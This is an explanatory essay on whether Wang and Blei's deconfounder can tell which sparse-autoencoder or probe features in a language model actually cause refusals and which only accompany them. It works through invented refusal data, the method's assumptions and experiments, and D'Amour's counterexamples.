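# Can the deconfounder tell causal features from concept-driven features in language models?

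## Features that cause behaviour and features that only accompany it

The deconfounder is a statistical method for estimating the effects of many variables at once when a hidden common cause drives several of them. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proposed it for problems such as genetics, where thousands of gene variants correlate with a trait partly because shared ancestry affects both. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face a similar problem. They can read thousands of numbers from a model's internal state that track recognisable properties of the text, and many of those numbers rise whenever the model does a particular thing, such as refusing a request. Some of them help produce the refusal, while others only respond to whatever in the prompt triggered it, and the model would still refuse without them. It is an open question whether the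 deconfounder can separate the two kinds using records of ordinary runs, without altering the model.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token position, called the activation at that layer and position. Each layer reads the activations from the layer below and adds to them. After the last layer, a final step converts the activation at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, so processing a 30-token prompt produces 840 activations, each containing 2,048 numbers.

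The individual entries mean little. A single one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model packs more properties into an activation than the activation has entries, by giving each property its own direction in the space of possible activations, which works as long as only a few properties are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to train one on a language model. It writes an activation h as

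h = c + A1·d1 + A2·d2 + … + e

Each d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary. Each A is a feature that measures how strongly its direction is present, and nearly all the A's are zero on any given token. The constant c is the same for every input, and e is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the A's. Many later SAEs drop the penalty, keep the largest few A's and set the rest to zero. One SAE for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 directions and uses 50 at a time.

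The reconstruction error e can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features. The patched model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features miss anything the model stores in e.

An SAE learns its dictionary without labels. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the feature, which is a number, from the concept, which is a quality of the text that can be described in words. Matching a concept to a feature is a guess made after training, usually by another language model that compares texts on which the feature is high with texts on which it is low.

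To build a probe, researchers choose a concept, label a set of texts for it, for example as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations on them, and train a simple classifier to recover the label. A linear classifier amounts to one direction in activation space, and the score it gives a new activation is a feature like any other. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations, so probes are at least as good as SAE features at detecting a concept that someone can name in advance.

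Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can detect a concept from activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, similarly notes that an SAE feature may predict sentiment without contributing to the model's own sentiment classification.

### The refusal example

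Suppose a researcher is studying a chat model that refuses harmful requests. For each prompt, the researcher records m features, A1 to Am, at one layer and at the last token. In causal inference, these are called the treatments, the variables whose effects the researcher wants to know. The outcome Y is the log-odds of refusal, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it complies. A log-odds of 0 means a 50 percent chance of refusal, 3 means about 95 percent, and −3 means about 5 percent. A shared concept U, "this request is harmful", influences both the features and the outcome, but the researcher has not recorded it.

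Suppose feature A1 is an input to the computation that produces refusals. Feature A2 detects weapon vocabulary, but no later computation that affects refusal uses it. People who make harmful requests mention weapons more often than people asking for recipes, so A2 is high on many of the prompts the model refuses. Both features therefore correlate with refusal in the recorded data, and A2 may well look like a refusal feature.

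*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, although the model there refuses because it lacks the answer, not because answering would be harmful. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 factual questions, nearly always opening with a statement about its knowledge cutoff. All 147 concerned matters after that cutoff, so one property of the questions accounts for all the refusals. A cluster of SAE features fired along with these refusals, including features for hedging, officialese, polite phrasing and apology. Kazei showed a causal effect for only one, feature 2191, which promotes the opening word "As". It fired on every refusal, but also on 49 percent of the wrong answers, and three other features separated refusals from wrong answers better. The apology feature fired on 97 percent of refusals, even though the model never apologised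 in them.

Choosing the feature with the strongest correlation would have selected the hedging feature and missed feature 2191. Kazei calls the evidence on the rest of the cluster correlational, so some of those features may still turn out to affect behaviour. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2025) likewise reports that, in models trained on artificial grammars, SAE features that correlated with a property of the input did not always affect the computation.

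### Confounding and adjustment

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes. Here, Y(a) is the log-odds of refusal that a prompt would yield if its features had the values a. Each prompt has a Y(a) for every possible a, but an ordinary run reveals only the one for the values its features actually took. The effect of a feature is the average difference between two potential outcomes, for instance with the feature on and with it off. Comparing prompts where the feature was on with prompts where it was off gives the same answer only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects refusal. A confounder is a variable that affects both the feature and the outcome, and so makes the groups differ.

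An invented data set shows how large this distortion can be. It has 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The two features, A1 and A2, are each on or off. Each is on in 400 of the 500 harmful prompts and 100 of the 500 harmless ones, and within each half the two switch on independently of each other. The log-odds of refusal start at −4, rise by 5 if A1 is on, and rise by 2 if the prompt is harmful. A2 has no effect on refusal. The table gives the average log-odds of refusal.

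| Prompts | A1 on | A1 off | Difference | A2 on | A2 off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | −2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless | 1 | −4 | 5 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| All | 2.6 | −3.6 | 6.2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the weapon feature, A2, seems to increase the log-odds by 3, enough to raise a prompt's chance of refusal from 12 to 73 percent. This apparent effect is entirely due to confounding, because four in five of the prompts with A2 on are harmful, compared with one in five of those with A2 off. The same imbalance inflates the estimate for A1 from 5 to 6.2.

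Adjustment repairs this by making the comparison inside each value of the confounder and then averaging over the values, in proportion to how common they are. Here both upper rows give 5 for A1 and 0 for A2, so the averages are 5 and 0, the true effects. In symbols, with E for an average,

E[Y(a)] = E[ E(Y | U, A = a) ]

where the outer average runs over U. The formula holds if U captures all the confounding. More exactly, once U is fixed, the values that the features happen to take must carry no further information about the potential outcomes. There must also be prompts to compare at each value of U.

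All of this assumed that the researcher knows U. Researchers could hire people to label the prompts for harmfulness, but the labellers' notion of harm may not match the one the model has learned, and with thousands of features there may be many shared concepts that nobody has thought to label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as a worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They point out that if the activations at some layer predict refusal accurately, the layer may influence refusal, or earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both. In their view, an intervention can tell these cases apart but a correlation cannot. The deconfounder is appealing because it seems to offer a way around this. Many features recorded together contain more information than one, and the way they vary together may reveal U.

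### The linear model

The simplest model that contains the whole problem has two lines:

A = aU + noise

Y = b1A1 + … + bmAm + gU + noise

In the first line, A is the list of all m features, and a is now a list of m weights that give how strongly the shared concept affects each feature. In the second line, each b is the effect of one feature on refusal, and g is what the concept contributes to refusal by routes that the measured features miss. The equations omit constants. In a language model, harmfulness can reach the output through features that are not on the researcher's list, through the SAE's error e, or through activations at other token positions. Wang and Blei use an outcome equation of this form as one of their examples, with an estimate in place of U.

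The question is then which of the b are zero. In the invented data, b1 is 5, b2 is 0 and g is 2. Each weight in a is 0.6, because harmfulness raises the share of prompts on which a feature fires from 0.2 to 0.8. Regressing Y on A1 and A2 without U gives coefficients of about 5.9 and 0.9, so leaving U out biases the estimates even when both features are included. Holding A1 fixed removes most of the spurious effect of 3 that A2 showed on its own. The other 0.9 remains because A2 still carries some information about U, and U itself influences Y.

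Real features fit these equations only roughly. SAE features are never negative and are mostly zero, and a concept may switch a feature on past some threshold, whereas the equations assume a linear increase. The equations also contain no products of features, so the effect of one feature cannot depend on the level of another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined activation patching, a standard technique that copies an activation from one run of a model into another and records the change in output. They found that the effect it assigns to a component also includes interactions between that component and others. Where such interactions are strong, no single b describes a feature's effect.

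### Direct and total effects

Each b measures a direct effect: the change in Y when one feature moves by one unit and all the other measured features stay where they are. The total effect also counts whatever the feature does by moving the others. If all the features come from the same layer, the two coincide, or nearly so. The SAE computes its features side by side from activations that already exist, and adding a little more of one direction does not set off changes in the other features at that layer. The b of such a feature still includes everything it sets in motion in later layers, since nothing in later layers is on the list. (Interpretability papers sometimes use "direct effect" more narrowly, for the part of an activation's influence that skips the later layers entirely.)

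The difference becomes serious when the list covers several layers. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that both models encode harm and refusal as separate sets of features, with the harm features affecting refusal through downstream refusal features. Suppose one unit of a harm feature raises a refusal feature by 0.8, each unit of the refusal feature adds 5 to the log-odds, and the harm feature has no other route. Its total effect is 4, but its b is 0 because b is defined with the refusal feature held fixed. A method that estimated every b perfectly would put this harm feature in the same class as the weapon detector, which would be a bad mistake for someone who wants to know why the model refuses. The running example avoids this problem by keeping all its features in one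 layer.

Mediation analysis is the branch of causal inference that studies effects passing through intermediate variables, called mediators. According to *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), its extensions to several mediators can divide a total effect among them without assuming that the mediators are independent or that their causal order is known. The deconfounder, by contrast, has to assume independence given U.

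### The competing positions

Wang and Blei propose estimating U from the dependence among the treatments, then adjusting for the estimate as if U had been measured. There are four positions against using this method here. The first is that even if the treatments are exactly independent given U, several different sets of b can fit the same data, so the data can't determine which is right. The second, argued in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020), is that regressing Y on all the treatments, without an estimated U, deals with the hidden concept at least as well and assumes less. The third is that the data are insufficient without a further assumption, for instance that most features have no effect on the outcome. Finally, many interpretability researchers see little reason to estimate effects from passive records when they can change a feature inside the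 running model and observe the result. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses natural runs to find candidate features and interventions to decide among them.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the deconfounder to SAE or probe features, so any claim about how well it would work on them is an inference from the statistical theory and from experiments run for other purposes. Wang and Blei did list neuroscience among its intended uses, with recorded neurons as the treatments and an animal's behaviour as the outcome, which is structurally very close to the language-model case.

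Several recent papers combine SAEs with causal inference but give the features a different role. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) adjusts for the features when the confounding lies in a text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to steer a model to produce texts that differ in a chosen respect, then estimates the effect of the texts. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025) treats the features as outcomes and searches them for the effects of a randomised trial in ecology. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also uses the term "deconfounder", but for a different quantity, which is computed from a language model's internal representation of a text and learned together with the outcome, whereas Wang and Blei build theirs from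 the treatments alone.

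## The case for the deconfounder

A concept that drives several features makes them correlate, and a researcher can measure that correlation without knowing what the concept is. In the invented data above, each feature is on in half of the prompts. If the two features were unrelated, both would be on in 25 percent of prompts, but both are on in 34 percent because harmful requests tend to switch on both. Wang and Blei built the deconfounder on this kind of excess correlation. They argue that a variable that accounts for all the dependence among the treatments (here, the features) must contain every confounder the treatments share. A researcher can then adjust for that variable without having to guess what the confounders are.

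### The algorithm

The first step is to fit a factor model to the treatments. The model gives each prompt i a hidden variable Zi, which may have several components, and gives each feature j its own parameters θj:

Zi ~ p(z)

Aij ~ p(a | Zi, θj), separately for each j

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". Because the model draws each feature separately, it builds in the conditional-independence condition:

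p(a1, …, am | z) = p(a1 | z) × p(a2 | z) × … × p(am | z)

At a fixed z, knowing the value of one feature doesn't help predict any other. Many standard models have this form. In probabilistic principal component analysis, each treatment is a weighted sum of the components of Z plus normally distributed noise, as in the first line of the linear model above. A mixture model sorts the prompts into a few classes. Poisson factorisation suits treatments that are counts, and a deep exponential family stacks several layers of hidden variables, like a neural network.

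This step does not use the outcome. If refusal records helped determine Z, Z could capture some of the later activity through which a feature causes refusal, and adjusting for Z would hide the effect the researcher wants to find.

The second step tests the factor model's fit. For each prompt, the researcher hides a random subset of the feature values, fits the model to the rest, and infers Z from the visible values. The fitted model then generates many simulated sets of values for the hidden entries. The predictive score is the share of these sets that are less probable under the model than the real hidden values. If the model is right, the real values resemble another simulated set, and the score should be around 0.5. If the model has missed a pattern in the features, the real values tend to be much less probable than the simulated ones, and the score drops towards 0.

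Wang and Blei accept a model that scores above 0.1, a threshold they describe as subjective. When several models pass, they advise choosing the one with the lowest capacity, which usually means the fewest hidden components, because extra flexibility makes the final estimates noisier. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, point out several limits of the method but count this check among its strengths. Few methods for hidden confounding offer a similar check. A pass is still weak evidence, because it means only that the check found no serious mismatch.

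Third, the researcher calculates the average value of Z for each prompt, given its features, and uses this as the substitute confounder, ẑ. Last, the researcher fits the outcome equation of the linear model above, with ẑ in place of U. A variant that often did better in the experiments replaces ẑ in the regression with the values that the factor model predicts for all the treatments at ẑ. The outcome model need not be linear, and Wang and Blei recommend testing it on held-out data too.

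### Why independence should be enough

The central argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that Z makes the features independent but fails to capture a confounder U that affects A1, A2 and refusal. Among prompts with the same value of Z, U still varies, and where U is high, both A1 and A2 tend to be high. A1 therefore helps to predict A2 even when Z is fixed. This contradicts the assumption that Z makes them independent, so no such U can exist.

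The argument doesn't require a theory of how refusal works, because U makes the features depend on one another regardless of how U affects the outcome. Z also doesn't have to match anything real. It can mix harmfulness with topic and tone, as long as the features are independent given Z.

The contradiction arises only if the confounder affects at least two recorded features. A confounder that affects only one creates no dependence among them, so the factor model can fit perfectly without it. Suppose that naming a prescription drug raises a single recorded feature and also makes refusal more likely through activations at unrecorded token positions. The feature will correlate with refusal at every value of Z, and the regression will give it a large b even if the feature has no effect on refusal.

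In *Multiple Causal Inference with Latent Confounding*, Ranganath and Perotte (2018) developed a parallel version of the method and applied it to 25,753 intensive-care visits, with 37 laboratory tests as treatments and length of stay as the outcome. Most of the estimates agreed with the medical literature, but higher creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function, appeared to go with shorter stays. They suspected that this result came from leaving out the patients' age, which, among the tests, mainly affects creatinine.

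Wang and Blei therefore assume that the researcher has measured every single-cause confounder, so that each Aj is independent of Y(a) given the measured background variables. They call this weaker than the usual assumption that the researcher has measured every confounder, and say it becomes more plausible as the number of treatments grows, because a confounder is then less likely to affect only one. They also assume no interference between units, so the features of one prompt do not affect refusal on another. Finally, they assume overlap, which means that the treatments can still take all their values at each value of the substitute, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare.

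### What the theorems cover

The theorems also require pinpointing, meaning that the treatments determine the substitute exactly. With two features like those in the invented data, the best guess at whether a prompt is harmful is wrong 20 percent of the time. The error rate falls to 2 percent with ten features and to about one in a million with 50. Wang and Blei rely on the same effect, in which the uncertainty about Z nearly disappears when there are many treatments and Z has few components.

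Pinpointing conflicts with overlap, because if the complete list of features determines Z, each combination of feature values occurs at only one value of Z. Wang and Blei prove three results that avoid this conflict in different ways.

One result concerns the effect of changing all the treatments together. It requires Z to be constant over whole regions of feature values, as it would be if Z sorted prompts into classes while the features varied continuously. Prompts in the same class then have the same Z, so an average difference in refusal between those with different feature values must come from the features. The result also requires the concept to add the same amount to the outcome whatever the features are, which is true of the linear model above.

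Someone studying refusal is more likely to want the effect of one feature or a few, and a separate theorem covers changes to a subset of the treatments. It requires overlap only for the chosen features. If Z is a weighted sum of all m features, for example, any m − 1 of them can vary freely at a fixed Z because the last one can offset their changes. The researcher compares prompts that have the same Z but differ in the chosen features. The other features do not distort the comparison because they are independent of the chosen ones at a fixed Z.

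The third result instead limits the question. A researcher can predict what would happen to a unit under different treatments as long as the new treatments imply the same Z. In Wang and Blei's example, one can ask what a James Bond film would have earned with the cast of the Bourne trilogy, also spy films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*. For refusal, one can ask whether the model would refuse a harmful prompt if it had the feature values of another harmful prompt, but not if it had those of a recipe request.

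### The 2020 restatement

Objections to the 2019 wording led to a cleaner version of the theory. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) begins by defining a multi-cause separator, a variable U that makes all the treatments independent given it and carries no more information than that requires. (The formal definition uses a σ-algebra, the collection of events that a variable settles.) A separator must also leave some randomness in every treatment, so no p(Aj | U) may be a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on one value.

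Without the ban on point masses, a researcher could set Z equal to the full list of features. The features would then be trivially independent given Z, because none of them could vary, and no comparison would be possible. The requirement that U be the smallest such variable excludes information about only one treatment. If part of U concerned only A1, the treatments would still be independent given the rest of U, so U would not be the smallest.

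The proof now uses two assumptions about the separator. The first is that at least one separator, together with the measured background variables, captures all the confounding. Wang and Blei credit this version of the "no single-cause confounder" assumption to Imai and Jiang. The second, pinpointing, is that every separator equals the same function of the treatments, f(A1, …, Am). Some separator removes the confounding by the first assumption, and there is only one separator by the second, so any separator a researcher finds removes the confounding.

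The case for the deconfounder therefore depends almost entirely on pinpointing. If several variables could make the features independent, the features alone would not show which one to adjust for. In *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) argue that making the features independent does not guarantee that confounding has been removed. Wang and Blei reply that the counterexamples violate the pinpointing assumption.

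Pinpointing also explains why the substitute cannot pick up single-cause variables. Extra features sharpen the estimate of a shared concept, but they add no information about a variable that affects only A1, and one noisy feature cannot determine such a variable exactly. In an earlier reply to their critics, Wang and Blei present this as a safeguard because it stops the substitute from absorbing something that a single feature causes. For the same reason, the substitute cannot adjust for single-cause confounders.

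In the same reply, Wang and Blei concede that pinpointing the shared confounder effectively amounts to observing it. They see this as the point of the method, because many treatments taken together can reveal a confounder that the data don't record directly.

Ranganath and Perotte start from the same two ideas, shared confounding and independence given the confounder, but use a different method to keep Z from copying the treatments. They penalise the information Z holds about each treatment beyond what the other treatments reveal. If the penalty is too heavy, Z holds no information about the treatments, and if it is too light, Z copies them. They set the penalty by leaving out a treatment, estimating Z from the others, and testing how well Z predicts the one left out.

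They also noticed a problem with the final regression. Z is computed from the treatments, so it contains no information about the outcome that the treatments lack, and a flexible regression on both can give Z no weight. They instead regress the outcome on Z and the residuals, the parts of the treatments that Z does not explain. They prove that this recovers the true effects as the numbers of treatments and observations both grow without limit, if Z has a fixed number of components and the treatments are independent and identically distributed given Z. In simulations with 50 treatments and 10,000 observations, their method matched or beat an adjustment based on principal components, and plain regression did badly when confounding was strong.

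### Wang and Blei's experiments

Two of the three studies by Wang and Blei simulate the outcome, so that the deconfounder's estimates can be compared with known true effects. The smoking study uses real survey data on 9,708 Americans from 1987. The treatments are marital status and cumulative exposure to smoking, the simulated outcome is medical expenses, and the confounder, which is withheld from the method, is the age at which a person last smoked. On the predictive check, a linear factor model failed with a score of 0.03, while a quadratic one passed with 0.12.

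The genetics study simulates people with 100,000 gene variants each, of which 99 percent have no effect on the trait. The variants and the trait both depend on ancestry, which is hidden. In a toy version with 5,000 people, the deconfounder used Poisson factorisation with 50 components and cut the root-mean-square error in the estimated effects by 17 percent, from 0.496 to 0.412. The full study covered 11 ways of generating the variants, at two noise levels. The table shows selected results in units of 0.01. It gives mean squared error for smoking and root-mean-square error for genetics, so values should only be compared within a row.

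| Study | Confounder ignored | Deconfounder | Confounder known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 24.48 | 17.51 | 5.14 |
| Genetics, three ancestral populations, strong signal | 49.66 | 41.05 | 40.27 |
| Genetics, ancestry varies by location, strong signal | 47.47 | 46.95 | 44.22 |
| Genetics, three ancestral populations, weak signal | 6.55 | 6.47 | 6.54 |

The second row is the strongest evidence for the method, which removed almost all the error that knowing the confounder would have removed. The deconfounder column shows only the most accurate factor model in each case. This favors the method less than it may seem to, because a researcher could have found these models without knowing the true effects. In the three genetics rows, the most accurate model, a deep exponential family, also had the highest predictive score. In the smoking study, choosing the simplest model that passes, together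 with a check on the outcome regression, selects the model in the table.

The results in the other rows are more mixed. In the smoking study, the deconfounder cut the squared bias from 24.19 to 11.55 but raised the variance from 0.28 to 5.95. Wang and Blei acknowledge this trade-off, which arises because estimating the substitute uses up some of the information in the data. The study also had only two treatments, far from the many-treatment setting in which pinpointing is plausible, so it provides little evidence about the theorems. When ancestry varied by location, the deconfounder removed only about a sixth of the removable error, and its predictive score of 0.10 gave some indication that it would do poorly. In the last row, it did better than a regression that included the true confounder. Including the confounder barely helped there, so the deconfounder's improvement is very unlikely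 to have come from removing confounding.

The predictive scores are also modest. The highest score among the passing models in the genetics study was 0.24, about halfway to the ideal of 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 separated useful models from useless ones in these simulations, but it may not do so for other kinds of data.

In another genetics experiment, Wang and Blei hid a growing share of the variants from the deconfounder, and its advantage over plain regression shrank. This is relevant to single-cause confounders because a confounder that affects many variants can become a single-cause confounder if the researcher records only one of them.

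The film study uses only real data, with 901 actors as treatments and the log revenue of 2,828 films as the outcome. The true effects are unknown, so Wang and Blei tested predictions on films unlike most of the training data, reasoning that a causal model's predictions should hold up better when the mix of films changes. On films in languages other than English, the average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −2.5 for plain regression, −2.1 with measured background variables and −1.5 with the best deconfounder models. On a random sample of films, with no such shift, plain regression did slightly better, with −1.1 against −1.2. This pattern is expected if the deconfounder found causes, but a model can also predict well on unusual films for other reasons, so the evidence is indirect.

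The individual estimates look sensible. The films whose casts lost the most credit included films in the *X-Men*, *Avengers* and *Ocean's* series. A series brings back the same actors and gets sequels because it makes money, so series membership is a shared confounder. The data given to the method did not include it.

### The case for language models

Geneticists used similar methods for more than a decade before the deconfounder was named. They commonly summarise people's gene variants with principal components, which largely track ancestry, and adjust for those components when looking for variants that affect a trait. Wang and Blei show that this and several other standard techniques are special cases of the deconfounder. An SAE produces data with a similar structure, in which each unit has thousands of measurements and a few broad influences affect many of them. Here too, researchers want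 to know which measurements matter.

Besides neurons, Wang and Blei mention vocabulary terms in text as treatments where a confounder is unlikely to affect only one. Extending their argument to SAE features is an inference from their assumptions, but a fairly good one on paper:

- An SAE can supply tens of thousands of features, so a concept that matters for refusal will probably affect more than one of them.
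- Prompts are cheap. The genetics simulations had at most 5,000 people for 100,000 variants, whereas a researcher can run a small model on millions of prompts, which helps to pay for the extra variance. The factor model does not even need the outcome, so most of those prompts can come from ordinary text.
- Features at the same layer and token do not cause one another. Wang and Blei advise against using treatments that do, because a valid substitute may then not exist.
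- Separate runs of a model with fixed weights cannot interfere with each other.
- The researcher can calculate the log-odds of refusal from the model's output probabilities, which is much less noisy than a single yes or no. In the genetics study, the method gained most where noise was low.

Suppose the invented refusal data had 50 features instead of two, all with the same firing rates as before, and only A1 affected refusal. The natural factor model is a mixture of two classes. With two features it would be impossible to fit, because the data give three independent proportions and the model has five unknowns (the size of one class and the firing rate of each feature in each class). Three features give seven proportions for seven unknowns, and 50 give far more proportions than unknowns.

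The model fitted to the 50 features has one class in which features fire about 80 percent of the time and another in which they fire about 20 percent. To check the model, the researcher hides ten features on each prompt, infers the class from the other 40, and compares the real values of the hidden ten with simulated ones. The score from this comparison should be near 0.5 because the model has the right form. The class assigned to each prompt is the substitute confounder. It matches the prompt's harmfulness in nearly every case, although the researcher has labelled nothing and does not know what the classes mean.

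The final regression then gives the true effects, which are 5 for A1 and 0 for the weapon feature A2 and the other 48 features. The substitute's coefficient is 2, which matches the true g. Plain regression on the same 50 features would be off by only about 0.06 per feature, so this example shows that the deconfounder can work but gives little reason to prefer it.

Real prompts differ in topic, language, length and tone as well as in harmfulness, and each of these can drive many features, so Z would need many components. Normal noise is a poor description of features that are mostly zero. A researcher could instead record only whether each feature fires and use logistic factor analysis, one of the models from the genetics study, which converts a weighted sum of hidden components into a probability. The researcher would have to drop features that almost never fire, because they offer too few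 comparisons. The next steps would be to add components until the predictive check passed, run the regression, and look for features that correlate strongly with refusal but have a b close to zero. If the assumptions hold, those features merely accompany the concept.

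## The case that independence does not reveal effects

The conditional-independence condition concerns only how the features relate to one another, not how they relate to the outcome. Critics of the deconfounder argue that it therefore cannot show whether a feature affects refusal, however well a factor model satisfies it. Confounding is a relation between the features and the potential outcomes, and an ordinary run shows only one potential outcome per prompt. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, conclude that "no fact about the observed data alone can be informative about ignorability", their term for the absence of remaining confounding.

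### Two worlds with the same data

The following example is invented, but it adapts a construction by D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. There are three features, and every variable follows a normal distribution with mean 0. The shared concept U has variance 1, and each feature is U plus its own noise, also with variance 1:

Aj = U + noise, for j = 1, 2, 3

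The outcome Y arises in one of two ways:

World A: Y = U + noise, where the noise has variance 1

World B: Y = 0.25A1 + 0.25A2 + 0.25A3 + noise, where the noise has variance 1.25

In world A, every b is 0 and g is 1, so the features have no effect on the outcome, and the concept affects it through paths the researcher did not record. In world B, every b is 0.25 and g is 0, so the concept affects the outcome only by changing the features.

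The features behave identically in the two worlds. Each has variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1 because they share U. Once U is fixed, the features vary only through their separate noise terms, so the conditional-independence condition holds in both worlds.

The two worlds also match in each feature's covariance with Y and in the variance of Y. In world A, each feature's covariance with Y is the variance of U, which is 1, and Y has variance 1 + 1 = 2. In world B, each feature's covariance with Y is 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 1. The sum of the three features has variance 12, so Y has variance 0.25² × 12 + 1.25 = 2.

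Means, variances and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution, so records from the two worlds are statistically identical. Neither predictive checks nor more data can tell the worlds apart. But raising one feature by 1 leaves Y unchanged in world A and raises it by 0.25 in world B.

The deconfounder's last step has this problem. The best estimate of U from the features is ẑ = (A1 + A2 + A3)/4. A regression of Y on the features and ẑ can put a coefficient of 1 on ẑ and 0 on each feature, or 0 on ẑ and 0.25 on each feature. Both make the same predictions, so they fit equally well.

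Many other worlds also fit, because any g works if each b is (1 − g)/4 and the outcome noise has variance 1.25 − g²/4. That variance cannot be negative, so each b must lie between about −0.31 and 0.81. Zheng, D'Amour and Franks (2021) proved a general version of this bound in *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. With a single treatment in the same linear model, the possible bias has no limit, so the factor model does help. But the range still includes negative, zero and strong positive effects, so it is not much use for sorting features.

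The data do settle some comparisons. Raising A1 by 1 and lowering A2 by 1 leaves Y unchanged in all of these worlds. More generally, Zheng and colleagues show that plain regression is unbiased for any change in the features that leaves the expected value of U unchanged. This is close to the Bond and Bourne comparison in the previous section. So if A1 had a larger effect than the other two features, a researcher could detect the difference from the data but could not tell whether the smaller effects were zero. The researcher would need to know that to call a feature a mere accompaniment.

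Wang and Blei reply that their theorems do not contradict D'Amour's results, because the theorems concern different quantities and add assumptions. One of those quantities is the effect of changing only some of the treatments, but targeting it does not resolve the example, where even the effect of a single feature is ambiguous. The pinpointing assumption does exclude the example, because three noisy features leave U with a variance of 0.25 and so fall well short of determining it. In *Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) later offered a theory without pinpointing, but it requires some function of the treatments to have no effect on the outcome. Critics say the method needs just this kind of assumption about the outcome.

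### Whether more features help

Recording more than three features does not always resolve the ambiguity. In a case D'Amour describes, as the number of treatments m grows, each one's loading (its weight in a, or how strongly U moves it) shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and so does its effect. His reason for shrinking the effects is that the variance of the outcome should not increase just because an investigator lists more treatments. The ambiguity then stays the same size relative to the true effects, even as m goes to infinity.

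With the numbers from the two-world example, 300 features with loadings of 0.1 contain as much information about U as three features with loadings of 1. The records fit both a world in which all 300 effects are 0 and a world in which each is 0.025. Raising every feature by the amount that one unit of U would raise it changes the outcome by 0 in the first world and by 0.75 in the second, the same changes as with three features.

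D'Amour notes that treatments can be added in other ways. If 50 features all keep loadings of 1, the variance left in U falls to about 0.02. Under Zheng and colleagues' formula, the range for a single effect in that version of world A narrows from 0.56 either side of the regression estimate to 0.14, while the range for raising all the features by 1 widens from 1.7 either side to 7.1. Zheng and colleagues conclude that determining the confounder more precisely makes the effect less precise. In this example, that holds for moving all the features together but not for moving one. So adding features can work for single effects, provided that each new feature adds fresh information about the concept and does not nearly duplicate the others.

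### Why a perfect factor model is not enough

D'Amour's main theorem shows that if the researcher assumes nothing about the form of the outcome model, the records do not determine the features' effects, except in the trivial case where there is no confounding. This holds even if U accounts for all the confounding and the researcher knows the exact joint distribution of U and the features, which is more than any real study could provide.

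The reason becomes clear when the joint distribution is split into three factors:

P(Y, A, U) = P(A, Y) × P(U | A) × c(Y, U | A)

The first factor comes from the records and the second from the factor model. The third, called a copula density, measures how the outcome and the concept are related among prompts with the same feature values. It equals 1 everywhere if they are unrelated. Independence among the features does not restrict it, and it cannot be determined from the records because they do not contain U.

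An invented example shows how much this factor can matter. The outcome is now whether the model refuses, and half of all prompts are harmful. Among 100 prompts with the same pattern of features, the model refused 80. The factor model correctly implies that 80 of the 100 were harmful, but the researcher does not know which prompts those were. Each row of the table fits these totals.

| Harmful prompts refused, of 80 | Harmless prompts refused, of 20 | Refusal rate if every prompt had this pattern |
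|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 60 | 20 | 87.5% |

The last column averages the refusal rates in the harmful and harmless groups, because the two are equally common overall. In the first row, the model refuses because the request is harmful, while in the second, harmfulness makes no difference once the features are fixed.

To test how an estimator behaves in this situation, D'Amour simulated 15,000 data points with six on/off treatments and fitted the model by maximum likelihood, with a weak penalty on the link between U and the outcome. By changing the penalty, he could move the estimate to arbitrary points in the range consistent with the data. A researcher who ran the analysis only once would see a single number, with no sign that the penalty had determined it.

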